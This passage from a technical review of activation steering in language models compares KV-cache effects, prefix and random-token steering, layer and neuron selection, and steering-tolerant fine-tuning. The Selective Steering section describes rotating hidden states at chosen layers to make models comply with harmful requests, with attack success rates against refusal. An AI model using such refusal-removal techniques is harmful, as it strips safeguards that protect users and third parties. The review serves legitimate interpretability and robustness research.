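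*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) provides more direct evidence for the cache. The method edits the stored keys and values once, after the model has processed the prompt, and makes no further edits. It reliably produced distinct reasoning styles, although it worked better for some styles than others.

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) recommends steering repeatedly, because replacing one token's hidden state had only a limited effect on the model's internal state at the next step. But the paper measured this effect at layer 16, the same layer it edited. Later tokens first read the altered state in the layer above, so the measurement can miss the effect that travels through the key-value cache.

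### Steered states can build up over a conversation

The cache also preserves every push of constant steering. Chat systems often keep it from one turn to the next, so each new token receives the vector directly and also attends to earlier tokens that received it. Let s be the share of a head's attention that goes to steered tokens. If steering doesn't change the attention weights, Zhu and Zhu's analysis implies that the head's output shifts by

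s λ W r,

where λ is the steering strength, r is the steering vector and W is the matrix that turns a hidden state into a value. At the first output token, s is zero if the prompt was not steered. After several long answers it might be 0.8. The indirect push therefore grows although nobody has raised the strength, and a setting that works in the first reply may be too strong by the tenth.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts across 20 turns with a persistent cache. They asked follow-up questions that required the model to remember the conversation. The table gives the percentage of replies that were fluent and expressed the concept.

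| Method | First reply | Last reply |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance steering | 93 | 80 |
| System prompt | 91 | 71 |
| Linear-AcT | 52 | 37 |
| Difference of means | 36 | 10 |

The difference-of-means vector failed because the model fell into repetition loops. Contrastive covariance steering, the researchers' own method, removes the parts of a vector that reflect variation shared with other concepts. It also adds a vector at every generated token, so steered states in the cache alone don't ruin a conversation, and the vector's direction evidently matters a great deal.

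The experiment doesn't show that the cache caused the decline, because the steered text also remained in the conversation. A cleaner test would be to recompute the cache without steering before each new turn. The text would stay the same, so any recovery in quality would come from replacing the altered states. The researchers also chose each method's strength on the first turn, and a weaker setting might have lasted longer.

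Rebuilding the cache this way could also work as a remedy, but it requires processing the conversation again at every turn. *Prompt-Activation Duality* (2026), by Kang, Liu and colleagues, instead changes the method to intervene in the attention step. Steering fewer positions is simpler. Over twenty replies of 300 tokens, steering one token per reply leaves 20 steered states in the cache instead of up to 6,000.

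### Prefix Steering

Zhu and Zhu tested this kind of brief intervention under the name Prefix Steering. It uses an ordinary steering vector but applies it only from the last prompt token onwards, for k positions:

c_t = c₀ if 0 ≤ t < k, and c_t = 0 afterwards.

Here c_t is the strength at position t, and position 0 is the last prompt token. With k = 1, the method never steers the output directly. With k = 5, it also steers the first four output tokens.

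The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. Three of the five tasks were to make answers safe, positive or polite. In the other two, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and give the answer on the last line, either in a box made with a typesetting command or in plain text. The researchers measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, in the first three tasks and with the accuracy of the solutions in the two formatting tasks.

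They built difference-of-means vectors from 100 positive and 100 negative sentences, or from 50 mathematics problems with and without the formatting instruction. They tested both adding the vector and COAST, a method from Nguyen and colleagues that rotates a hidden state to a chosen angle from the steering direction while limiting the change to other features.

They tried nine layers and, for plain addition, strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of a hidden state. On 50 tuning examples, they looked for the combination with the highest target score among those that kept at least 80% of the unsteered model's general ability. Prefix and full steering used the same layer but could use different strengths.

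In OLMo 3 7B, steering only a short prefix kept most of full steering's gain in safety and preserved more accuracy on MMLU-Pro. Across steering strengths, steering one or five tokens also gave a better Pareto frontier than full steering. Increasing the strength partly made up for a shorter prefix, but with full steering it added little safety and substantially reduced accuracy.

In the wider comparison, steering only a short prefix also often kept much of the control and generally preserved more ability, but full steering gave stronger control in some cases. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering did better on safety and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that an instruction to use plain text has to overcome models' existing tendency to put mathematical answers in boxes.

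They also tested schedules that weaken the push gradually. One of them was

c_t = c₀ exp(−t/128).

After 128 tokens, this schedule still applies 37% of the original strength, and over a long answer its total steering is about 128 times what it applies at the first token, so it is much closer to full steering than to a one-token prefix. Full steering and the gradual or adaptive schedules gave more control than short prefixes in several settings, but they didn't consistently do better on both control and ability. Steering one token generally preserved more ability, while steering five gave more control but lost some ability.

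An older approach is to weaken the steering as generation proceeds. In *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (2024), a diminishing schedule kept text more fluent than the other schedules tested while still steering effectively. However, the best strength varied widely between properties. A strength of 1 was enough for safe answers and barely affected fluency, while even slight steering towards a formal or informal style produced high perplexity.

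A finer search for the best strength would strengthen the case for Prefix Steering. The strengths tested were a factor of ten apart, so the search would have missed the best strength for full steering if it was 0.3. The limit on lost ability was also generous, since it allowed a score of 50% to fall to 40%. Safety is also a favourable task for brief steering, because a model's first few tokens largely determine whether it refuses. A model that refused ordinary questions would score worse on MMLU-Pro, but the tests did not include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they don't show whether brief, strong steering causes more or fewer false refusals than constant, weak steering.

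### Trading positions for strength

How strong must a single push be to replace many weaker ones? Zhu and Zhu answer this for one attention head. If the attention weights stay fixed, steering a set of positions S at strength λ has the same effect on the head's output as steering one position j in that set at strength

β* = λ Σ a_i / a_j,

where the sum runs over the positions in S. Suppose the steered positions hold 60% of the attention, the chosen token holds 4%, and λ is 0.1. Then

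β* = 0.1 × 0.60 / 0.04 = 1.5.

The single push has to be 15 times as strong. Both interventions then add 0.06 times the same vector to the output, because 0.1 × 0.60 = 1.5 × 0.04.

The rule is approximate because steering also changes the keys, and with them the attention weights. If adding the vector at strength 1 raises a token's attention score by c, adding it at strength β multiplies the token's weight by exp(βc). The error is therefore larger when steering is concentrated on one token. With c = 0.5 in the example, the combined share of the many weakly steered positions rises only from 60% to 61%, while the single token's share doubles from 4% to 8%, so it contributes 0.12 times the vector instead of 0.06.

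On 100 harmful requests, Zhu and Zhu compared steering 128 positions at a strength of 0.1 with steering one position at various strengths. Of the strengths they tried, β* gave the smallest average difference in attention output. They didn't use β* to set strengths in their behavioural tests, because an exact imitation of full steering might reproduce its damage. Attention shares also differ between heads and between tokens, so no single value of β* fits a whole answer.

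By the same arithmetic, the effect of brief steering can fade as the answer grows. If the chosen token's share of attention falls from 4% to 1%, its contribution falls from 0.06 to 0.015. The target behaviour then depends more on the text the model has already written.

### Steering tokens at random

*A Coin Flip Per Token* makes no assumption about which positions matter. It steers each token with probability p:

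h′ = h + m αv,

where m is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The vector v combines ten features from a sparse autoencoder. The researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B away from toxicity and towards fear or sadness, in answers of up to 128 tokens. They chose the strength under constant steering and kept it fixed as they lowered p.

In Llama, steering half the tokens kept more than 95% of the reduction in toxicity, but keeping more than 75% of the gain for the two emotions required steering about 70% of tokens. The contrast is sharper in the full results for Gemma. The table gives the reduction in a toxicity classifier's score and the increase in the probability that another classifier assigned to fear.

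| Tokens steered | Reduction in toxicity | Increase in fear |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 71% | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Steering 29% of tokens instead of 87% kept 73% of the reduction in toxicity but only 22% of the increase in fear. The effect on fear fell faster than the number of steered tokens, so the average effect per steered token was smaller.

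In Gemma's toxicity test, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of steered tokens, so sparse steering did less damage. Weaker steering also does less damage, and random steering at p = 0.5 applies the same average push as constant steering at half the strength, with more variation from token to token. Comparing those two settings directly would show whether leaving some tokens unsteered helps in itself or whether the benefit comes from less steering overall. The best strength for fear also tended to rise as p fell, which suggests that frequency and strength partly substitute for each other.

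To protect fluency, all the main experiments restored each steered hidden state to its original length, limited its component along the steering direction and penalised repeated words. In a subset of Gemma's toxicity test, these measures lowered perplexity from about 82 to 30 and cut repetition to about a third. Random steering without them might produce much worse text.

A second version decides at random, once per answer, whether to steer a leading window of 32 or 64 tokens. Its published averages include unsteered answers, so dividing the average change by p, the probability of steering, roughly estimates the effect on steered answers. In Gemma, a 32-token window lowered toxicity by about 0.20 to 0.26, almost as much as steering 87% of all tokens. The same window raised fear by only 0.08 to 0.12, and a 64-token window by 0.10 to 0.18, compared with 0.25 for the densest random steering.

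Steering only the early token positions was therefore nearly enough to prevent toxic text, but not enough to keep a story frightening. This may be because a non-toxic opening makes a non-toxic continuation likely, whereas a story has to keep adding frightening details to stay frightening.

### Vectors trained for a few prompt tokens

A vector built for constant steering may not be the best one for steering only a few tokens. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained vectors to steer a few tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt. For each concept, they used 72 instructions with answers that expressed it, and adjusted the vector to make those answers more probable. They trained the strength together with the direction, so they didn't have to search for a suitable strength afterwards.

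They first compared steering at different token positions on ten concepts per model. The overall score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of ratings for the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The table gives the best overall score for each choice of positions, with the best rating for the concept alone in brackets.

| Steered positions | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
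| Every prompt and output token | 0.65 (0.97) | 0.86 (1.17) | 0.93 (1.27) |
| Whole prompt | 0.54 (1.12) | 0.71 (1.41) | 0.88 (1.58) |
| First four prompt tokens | 0.59 (0.63) | 0.73 (0.85) | 0.94 (0.97) |
| Last four prompt tokens | 0.69 (0.83) | 0.77 (1.03) | 1.08 (1.24) |
| First two and last two | 0.70 (0.82) | 0.92 (1.14) | 1.16 (1.33) |

Steering the whole prompt expressed the concepts most strongly but gave poor answers overall, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a fully steered prompt breaks down at low strengths. Steering two tokens at each end of the prompt gave the best balance in all three models, and steering eight tokens instead of four didn't improve it.

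In a larger test, with 500 concepts for the Gemma models and 100 for Qwen, the prompt-only vectors again scored higher than vectors trained for every token. With the better of two training objectives, they scored 0.80 versus 0.77 in the smaller Gemma model, 0.91 versus 0.89 in the larger one, and 1.10 versus 0.98 in Qwen. A written instruction still did better in the larger Gemma model, scoring 1.08.

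The difference in damage was much larger. Bao and colleagues tested the steered models on tinyGSM8K, a short version of a mathematics benchmark, with prompts of about 1,000 tokens. These are the results with the simpler training objective:

| Measure | Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | Unsteered | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Accuracy (%) | Written instruction | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 |
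| Accuracy (%) | Every token steered | 10.7 | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| Accuracy (%) | Four prompt tokens steered | 50.5 | 68.4 | 78.2 |
| Steering score | Written instruction | 1.03 | 1.33 | 1.47 |
| Steering score | Every token steered | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Steering score | Four prompt tokens steered | 0.36 | 0.49 | 1.04 |

Constant steering left the models almost unable to do mathematics. Steering only four tokens avoided most of that loss, but it also lowered steering scores in the two Gemma models. Some of the preserved accuracy probably came from weaker control, since four tokens are a tiny part of a 1,000-token prompt. Weaker control can't explain Qwen's result, because its accuracy and steering score were both higher with four steered tokens than with constant steering. In every model, a written instruction gave higher accuracy and a higher steering score than either kind of steering.

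The researchers also tested versions of users' questions that told the model to avoid the concept. Constant steering at full strength, with the better training objective, resisted these instructions best. Lowering its strength to 80% or 50% still left a tradeoff between resistance and benchmark accuracy, and the prompt-only vectors balanced the two better. This suggests that steering fewer positions can have benefits beyond those of weaker steering.

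Bao and colleagues say that ordinary vectors, including difference-of-means vectors, can't simply be reused to steer only the prompt, because the best directions differ and a new strength has to be found. Zhu and Zhu got good results by applying difference-of-means vectors to one token, though they did search for new strengths. They also steered broad behaviours such as politeness and refusal, while Bao and colleagues tried to insert hundreds of specific concepts into unrelated answers. Special training may matter more for inserting specific concepts, but no experiment has compared specially trained and ordinary vectors on the same tasks.

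### When control has to last

The formatting tasks are the best evidence that brief steering can have a late effect. Zhu and Zhu allowed up to 4,096 tokens for each mathematical solution, and steering at the start still influenced how the model wrote its final line. But the model only had to do one thing correctly at the end. A persona, an emotional tone or a ban on certain content has to hold in every paragraph, and the results for fear show that steering over a short window can be much less effective than constant steering, even within 128 tokens.

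Steering only at the start also comes too early for input that arrives after the prompt. If an assistant finds a harmful instruction on a web page halfway through a task, the steered token precedes the text that requires caution. Applying the vector again after each new input would address this, but neither Zhu and Zhu nor Bao and colleagues tested it.

Occasional steering throughout the answer is a possible compromise. *VERS* (2026) steers a reasoning model at paragraph breaks, about 36 times in one answer, so only about 1% of tokens come directly after an edit. At those tokens, steering changed the probability of the next word by a median factor of 793. To check whether the edits wore off or gradually damaged the model, the researchers compared early and late parts of the answer and found that the effect didn't fade and repetition fell. Repetition stayed flat when they added a random vector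 of the same length at the same places, so the fall came from the vector's direction and not from the interruptions.

More frequent steering doesn't help if the vector is unreliable. *ChainSearch* (2026) tested vectors intended to make a model reason correctly on 512 problems from an artificial arithmetic task. It compared steering once, before the first arithmetic step, with steering before every step and with steering at several kinds of position. Steering more often changed more answers, but most of the additional changes were for the worse.

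The effect of brief steering could persist through the altered states or through the text they produce, and Zhu and Zhu's experiments don't separate the two. A researcher could separate them by steering the last prompt token, letting the model write twenty tokens, and then replacing the altered cache with one computed from the same text without steering. If the behaviour continued, the text would be enough to sustain it. If it stopped, the model would still have been relying on the steered token, whose share of attention tends to shrink as the answer grows.

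## Which layers and which neurons should be steered?

Steering a single token still requires choosing a layer and which entries of the token's hidden state to change there. A good choice of layer can make the target effect several times larger. There is less evidence that it also reduces damage, because most studies choose layers by target effect alone.

### Why the layer matters

A change in an early layer passes through almost the whole model, so later layers can amplify, transform or cancel it. The model may also not represent the target concept yet, in which case the vector has little to modify. A change in a late layer may come after earlier layers have determined the next word.

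*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested late steering in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a 28-layer model that accepts text, sound and images. Probes trained on sounds and images recognised emotion in text best at the last layer, layer 27 (counting from 0). The researchers then added a vector for joy at different layers, always scaled to 12% of the hidden state's length, and used a classifier to estimate how joyful the output was.

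| Steered layers | Change in probability of joy | Change with a random vector |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | +0.021 | +0.019 |
| 18 | +0.152 | −0.067 |
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | −0.098 |

The joy vector had no more effect than a random vector at the layer where probes worked best. That was the last layer, so no later layer could process the change or store it in the key-value cache. The paper's headline result, a 26-fold difference, compares steering one layer with steering four. Between single layers, the difference is about sevenfold, and the confidence interval for layer 18 just includes zero because the test used only 30 prompts. Across three models, steering worked best between 48% and 74% of the way through the network, while the best layer for probing ranged from 29% to 100%.

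Probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which layers to steer. CAST detects harmful prompts at one layer and applies the steering vector at other, separately chosen layers. DSAS uses probe accuracy only to skip layers where its gate would be unreliable.

The best layer also depends on the behaviour and the model. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), the best layer for refusal was 20 in a Qwen model, 10 in a Llama model and 8 in a Mistral model. For sycophancy, the best layers in the same models were 14, 14 and 19.

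The best layer to steer varies even from one input to the next. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, measured steerability, the rate at which a model's preference for the target answer grows with steering strength. The best layer for a single question was on average 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer in the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, and 6.5 layers away in a 40-layer Qwen model. Choosing the best layer for every question in hindsight raised Llama's steerability by 55%. A small network that predicted the layer from the question raised it by 19%. The network also increased, from 75% to 85%, the share of questions on which steering moved the model in the intended direction. Ratings by a judge model showed no substantial loss of fluency or coherence, but they provide little evidence about other abilities, such as mathematics or refusal.

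### Steering several layers adds up

A vector added at layer 10 is still part of the hidden state when another arrives at layer 12. Suppose an engineer adds a vector of length 1 at each of K layers, and any two of these vectors have a cosine similarity of c. Ignoring what the layers in between do, the total push has length

√( K + K(K − 1)c ).

Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, found that the vectors at the most effective layers of Llama 3 8B had an average similarity of 0.65. At that similarity, steering three layers pushes 2.6 times as hard as steering one. Dividing the strength by √K, where K is the number of steered layers, as they did in half of their tests, still leaves a push 1.5 times as strong as steering one layer.

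They steered the model towards saying it wants to create allies, and measured the average probability of the answer expressing that desire on 100 yes-or-no questions. One method steered the same layers for every question, choosing those with the largest average effects. The other used a small network to choose layers for each question.

| Number of steered layers | Same layers for every question | Layers chosen for each question |
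|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 89.2% | 95.3% |
| 3 | 80.6% | 97.1% |

Steering at three fixed layers lowered the average probability of the matching answer, but the effect differed sharply between questions. On the 44 questions where the model had been less than 99% sure of the matching answer, that probability rose by 39 points. For the overall average to fall, it must have dropped by about 32 points on the other 56, where the vectors reversed answers that had needed no steering.

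The advantage of choosing layers for each question may come mostly from knowing which answer to push towards. Nelwan and Wicaksono also tested a simpler method that predicts whether the matching answer is yes or no and then uses one of two fixed sets of three layers. When both methods used the same rule for deciding how many layers to steer, the simpler one matched or beat the layer-choosing network in 19 of 24 comparisons.

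Several small changes across layers, in well-chosen directions, can apparently disturb a model less than one large change at a single layer. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses features from sparse autoencoders to coordinate its changes across several layers. On inputs that were already safe, it raised perplexity from 27.5 to 30.4, compared with 41.8 and 46.0 for two versions of single-layer steering.

### Steering where two classes have opposite signs

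In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) propose a rule that finds suitable layers without testing each one. They steered models to comply with harmful requests, so in their experiments a higher attack success rate means steering worked better.

Their method computes a difference-of-means vector at every layer from 416 harmful and 416 harmless prompts. From these candidates, it keeps the one with the highest average cosine similarity to the others, d, and uses it throughout the model. It steers layer k only if

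(μ_harmful · d)(μ_harmless · d) < 0,

where the two μ are the group means at that layer. If the means project onto d at 3 and −2, the product is −6 and the layer qualifies. If they project at 9 and 2, the product is 18 and the method leaves the layer alone, even though the groups are further apart. In the early layers of Qwen 2.5 7B, both groups project close to zero and overlap. Opposite signs appear in the middle layers.

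A sign test suits this method because it rotates hidden states around zero instead of adding a vector. The rotation takes place in a plane spanned by d and a second direction, which captures how the candidate directions vary from layer to layer. If a hidden state has coordinates a and b in that plane, a rotation by the angle θ gives

a′ = a cos θ − b sin θ,
b′ = a sin θ + b cos θ.

The rotation doesn't change the hidden state's components outside the plane or its length. For example, a 90° rotation turns (3, 4) into (−4, 3), and both have length 5.

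Dang and Ngo tested the layer rule by applying the same rotation to different sets of layers. The table gives attack success rates according to the HarmBench classifier.

| Steered layers | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| First half | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Second half | 3.8% | 0.0% | 24.0% |
| All | 30.8% | 54.8% | 27.9% |
| Opposite signs only | 74.0% | 84.6% | 68.3% |

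The rule selected layers where this rotation works. But the researchers chose the angle that worked best for those layers, and the other sets of layers might do better at different angles. The comparison also covers only refusal and attack success, so it cannot show whether steering fewer layers preserved other abilities.

Their main experiment compares complete steering methods and provides evidence on model abilities. One method, Adaptive Angular Steering, acts at all layers. The table gives accuracy on 100 GSM8K mathematics problems, with attack success in brackets.

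| Model | Unsteered | Vector addition | Adaptive Angular Steering | Selective Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 70% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 8% (74%) | 69% (83%) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 88% (0%) | 0% (51%) | 85% (70%) | 88% (85%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% (6%) | 64% (74%) | 88% (78%) | 88% (78%) |

Selective Steering kept mathematical ability almost intact in all three models. It had a large advantage over Adaptive Angular Steering in the smallest model and none in Llama. In the three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the two methods were within a point of each other on attack success and within three points on mathematics. However, Adaptive Angular Steering lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's score on a truthfulness test by 16 points, while Selective Steering did not lower it.

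Dang and Ngo credit part of their success to preserving length, which they say the original Angular Steering fails to do. But Angular Steering also preserves length, because it replaces the coordinates (a, b) with (r cos θ, r sin θ), where r = √(a² + b²). Their proof shows only that the hidden state changes, not that its length does. The two methods differ because Angular Steering turns every hidden state *to* the angle θ, while Selective Steering turns it *by* θ. When Dang and Ngo switched to the older formula at the same layers, attack success in Qwen 2.5 3B fell from 84.6% to zero. But they kept the angle they had chosen for their own formula, and the same angle produces a different rotation in the older one.

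### Choosing the layer first and the strength second

Raj, who tested steering under capability budgets, chose the layer and the strength in separate steps. Raj first compared the behaviour at strengths of 1 and −1 in every layer to find the layer with the largest gap. Raj then tried eight strengths, from −2 to 2, in a nine-layer window around that layer, and kept the layer with the largest combined gain in the two directions. Raj used the capability benchmarks only after choosing the layer, to limit the strength.

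A raw strength means little across layers, because hidden states grow longer as they pass through a model. Raj therefore reports the dose relative to the hidden state:

η = |α| m / r,

where m is the length of the steering vector and r is the average length of an unsteered hidden state at that layer. A vector of length 4 at a strength of 1.5 has a dose of 0.3 where hidden states have length 20, but only 0.1 where they have length 60.

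The useful layers formed a narrow band in each model. They were layers 11 to 13 in Llama 2 7B, 12 to 16 in Llama 3.1 8B and 13 to 15 in Mistral 7B, all of which have 32 layers. In Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28, they were layers 17 to 19. These are 63–70% of the way through the model, compared with 35–52% in the others, so a layer number chosen for a Llama model would probably be too early in Qwen.

Layer choice did not make a strict budget easy to meet. At a budget of 1 percentage point, 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction had no usable steering strength. In 23 of the other 24, the target effect persisted on new questions, but most of them exceeded the budget on the benchmarks.

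Choosing the layer by target effect may also favour layers with large side effects, because the layer that moves the target most may move every other behaviour most too. In a separate test, Raj steered each behaviour at a fixed dose of 0.2 and measured how far the six others moved. The average change was 0.036 at 42% of the way through the model, and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the six other depths tested. In the three 32-layer models, 42% corresponds to layer 13, which the selection procedure chose in 15 of 21 cases. Comparing layers at equal target effect would be fairer, but Raj fixed the layer before looking at any side effects.

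The settings that Raj chose for the 3-point budget also harmed abilities outside the three benchmarks. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose by 6.6% on average. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.2 points on average, but each test had only 64 problems, and the decline was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 settings. Perplexity tended to rise more at higher relative doses (rank correlation 0.82), so a developer who cannot test every ability could treat a high dose as a warning sign, even when the benchmarks look fine.

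The selection procedure also relied on multiple-choice questions, and the chosen settings did not always work in written answers. Steering changed sycophancy as intended, with a judge model rating it 1.35 out of 4 under negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 under positive steering. But the hallucination rating rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 under both negative and positive steering.

### Choosing neurons within a layer

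A vector added at the right layer still changes every entry of the hidden state. *GAPS* calls these entries neurons. It also tests whether each one carries any information about the unwanted behaviour and whether it is expressing that behaviour now.

The first test uses the AUROC, another name for the AUC: here, the probability that the neuron's value is higher in unwanted text than in wanted text. A value of 0.5 means that the neuron carries no information. If there are n examples of each kind, chance alone gives the AUROC a standard deviation of

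σ₀ = √( (2n + 1) / (12n²) ).

The method keeps a neuron if its AUROC is more than 7σ₀ from 0.5. With 700 examples of each kind, σ₀ is 0.0154, so the method discards neurons with AUROCs between about 0.39 and 0.61.

The second test runs at every token. It models the neuron's values in each kind of text as a normal distribution and steers the neuron only if its current value is more likely under the unwanted distribution. The complete rule is

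h′ = h + α g(h) (s ⊙ q(h)) ⊙ v,

where g is a token-level gate such as DSAS, s and q hold a 0 or 1 for each neuron from the two tests, and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry.

Suppose a neuron averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in non-toxic text, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Its AUROC is 0.92, so it passes the first test. The steering vector's entry for this neuron is the difference between the averages, −2. With the token gate fully open and a strength of 1, two possible values give these results:

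| Current value | Probability that it comes from toxic text | After ordinary steering | After GAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.4 | 69% | −0.6 | −0.6 |

GAPS leaves the first value unchanged because it already looks non-toxic. Ordinary steering would move it 1.5 standard deviations below the non-toxic average. However, the gate is binary, so a value of 0.99 would stay the same while a value of 1.01 would be shifted by the full amount.

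Real neurons can be much less informative. In the toxicity experiment, with 5,000 examples of each kind, an AUROC of 0.541 is enough for a neuron to pass the first test. If a neuron's two averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, its AUROC is 0.56, and the second test identifies the right kind of text only 54% of the time. The method has to rely on many such weak signals adding up.

The researchers tested GAPS on Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 1.7B, using ten continuations of each of 500 prompts. They used the strongest setting that raised perplexity by at most 5% and lowered the probability of correct MMLU answers by at most 3%. They also tried replacing the normal-distribution test with a simpler rule that steers a neuron whenever its value is within 2.5 standard deviations of the toxic average. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations.

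| Neuron-level tests | Gemma with DSAS | Gemma with CAST | Qwen with DSAS | Qwen with CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (token gate only) | 3.52 | 3.70 | 4.06 | 3.56 |
| AUROC | 2.06 | 2.78 | 3.18 | 3.20 |
| Range rule | 3.80 | 4.52 | 2.60 | 2.52 |
| Normal distribution | 1.26 | 3.06 | 1.86 | 2.16 |
| AUROC and normal distribution (GAPS) | 0.48 | 2.14 | 2.32 | 2.12 |

Without steering, toxicity was 6.52% in Gemma and 6.42% in Qwen. GAPS improved on the token gate in all four cases. The largest improvement was in Gemma with DSAS, where toxic continuations fell from 176 to 24 out of 5,000. Most of the gain came from the normal-distribution test. In Qwen with DSAS, that test did better alone than with the AUROC test, although the gap of 23 continuations could be noise. The range rule made Gemma worse because it compares a value only with toxic text. In the worked example, it would steer any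 value between −0.5 and 4.5, which includes 69% of non-toxic values.

A second task was to remove mentions of concepts such as babies or clouds. In Gemma, GAPS with CAST reduced mentions to 49% of their unsteered level, compared with 65% for CAST alone. The improvement was smaller in Qwen, where GAPS with CAST reduced mentions to 61% and CAST alone to 67%.

The researchers chose the threshold of 7σ₀ by testing five values on Gemma with DSAS, the setting that produced the 0.48% result. This probably makes the result look only slightly better than it should, since toxicity stayed between 0.40% and 0.70% at all five values. A larger doubt is whether the results extend to other models and layers. The experiments used two small models and steered only the fifteenth layer, except for a repeat of the toxicity test at layer 18, which gave the same ranking. The second test also assumes that a neuron's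 value is equally likely to come from either kind of text. If only 1% of the tokens that reached the second test were toxic, a test with the correct odds would steer the neuron in the example only when its value exceeded 3.3.

Selecting entries can also create new side effects, because it changes the vector's direction. For example, the steering vector (0.6, 0.8) has a dot product of zero with an unrelated feature whose direction is (0.8, −0.6), so adding the full vector does not change that feature. If selection removes the second entry, the vector becomes (0.6, 0) and the dot product rises to 0.48, so steering now changes the feature too.

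### Weighing each neuron's benefit against its cost

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CANS*, measure the cost of changing each neuron directly. They work with the neurons of the feed-forward step, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. Each of these neurons adds a fixed direction to the hidden state, in proportion to its activation. CANS multiplies neuron j's activation by

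a_j = 1 + c g_j / (F_j + λ).

Here g_j measures how much amplifying the neuron promotes the target behaviour, such as producing words of refusal after a harmful request. F_j measures how quickly changing the neuron raises the KL divergence on general text. The small constant λ prevents division by near-zero values, and c sets the overall strength to fit a KL budget. If two neurons promote the target behaviour equally but F_j + λ is ten times as large for one, that neuron gets a tenth of the adjustment.

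The researchers compared CANS with a version that selects neurons by their benefit alone and scales them all equally. Both improved the safety of Llama 3 8B by about the same amount, but the simpler version lowered the model's mean score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following by 8.6 points, while CANS lowered it by 3.6.

CANS also did well against earlier methods for selecting neurons. In Qwen 3 4B, it reduced the share of prompts that led to toxic text from 19.2% to 1.0% with no loss of average capability. AurA, which dampens neurons that distinguish toxic text, reduced it to 10.8% and lost 1.5 points of capability. In Llama 3.1 8B, H-Neurons lowered hallucination from 17.8% to 0.3% but lost 17.4 points, while CANS lowered it to 0.8% and lost 0.1. These figures come from each method's strongest setting, and H-Neurons might have lost much less capability at a weaker one.

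CANS estimates the damage from changing each neuron separately, so it can miss damage that appears only when several neurons change together. It also builds the new scales into the model's weights, which adds no running time but applies the change to every input. On harmful requests, it reduced Qwen's attack success rate from 15.5% to 1.8% by making refusal words more likely. The most likely side effect of such a change is false refusals, which none of the three capability tests measures.

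## Can a model be trained to tolerate steering?

A steered model gives worse answers partly because training never exposed its later layers to steered hidden states. KL-then-steer (KTS), which Stickland and colleagues introduced in 2024, addresses this by fine-tuning the model to make its usual predictions on ordinary prompts even while steered. It does not change the steering vector. On Llama 2 7B, KTS removed most of the loss in answer quality at a moderate steering strength. However, ordinary safety fine-tuning made the same model harder to jailbreak with no greater loss in quality.

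### How KL-then-steer works

KTS trains a copy of the model and keeps the original for comparison. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick a concept at random, such as crime or anger. Sample 5 to 10 pairs of sentences, each with one sentence about the concept and one about a harmless subject such as tennis, and compute the difference-of-means vector v.
2. Draw a strength k at random between −c and c, where c is the maximum strength.
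3. Run the copy with kv added and the original without it on a batch of requests from UltraChat, a dataset of everyday conversations.
4. Adjust the copy to bring its predictions closer to the original's.

The quantity to minimise is the average, over random vectors and strengths, of

KL( p_θ(· | x, kv) ‖ p₀(· | x) ),

where p_θ is the steered copy's distribution over next tokens for prompt x, and p₀ is the unsteered original's. In 12.5% of batches the copy runs without steering, so that it also keeps its normal behaviour when nobody steers it. In early experiments, this loss worked better than fine-tuning the copy on the original's written answers. A reinforcement learning variant gave similar results but took about ten times as long.

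The training changes the weights only through a low-rank adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix:

W′ = W + BA.

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the rank is 128, B and A together contain about 1 million numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Training on 200,000 examples took about 12 hours on one GPU. An engineer can then add different steering vectors to different requests without retraining the model.

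The random sign of k affects what the copy can learn. In the simple linear picture, steering shifts a reading w·h by k(w·v). If training can change w and also add a constant b to the reading, the average squared error is

E[ (k(w·v) + b)² ] = c²(w·v)²/3 + b².

This is zero only if w·v and b are both zero. The copy therefore has to become insensitive to the direction v, and can't just learn to subtract a typical push.

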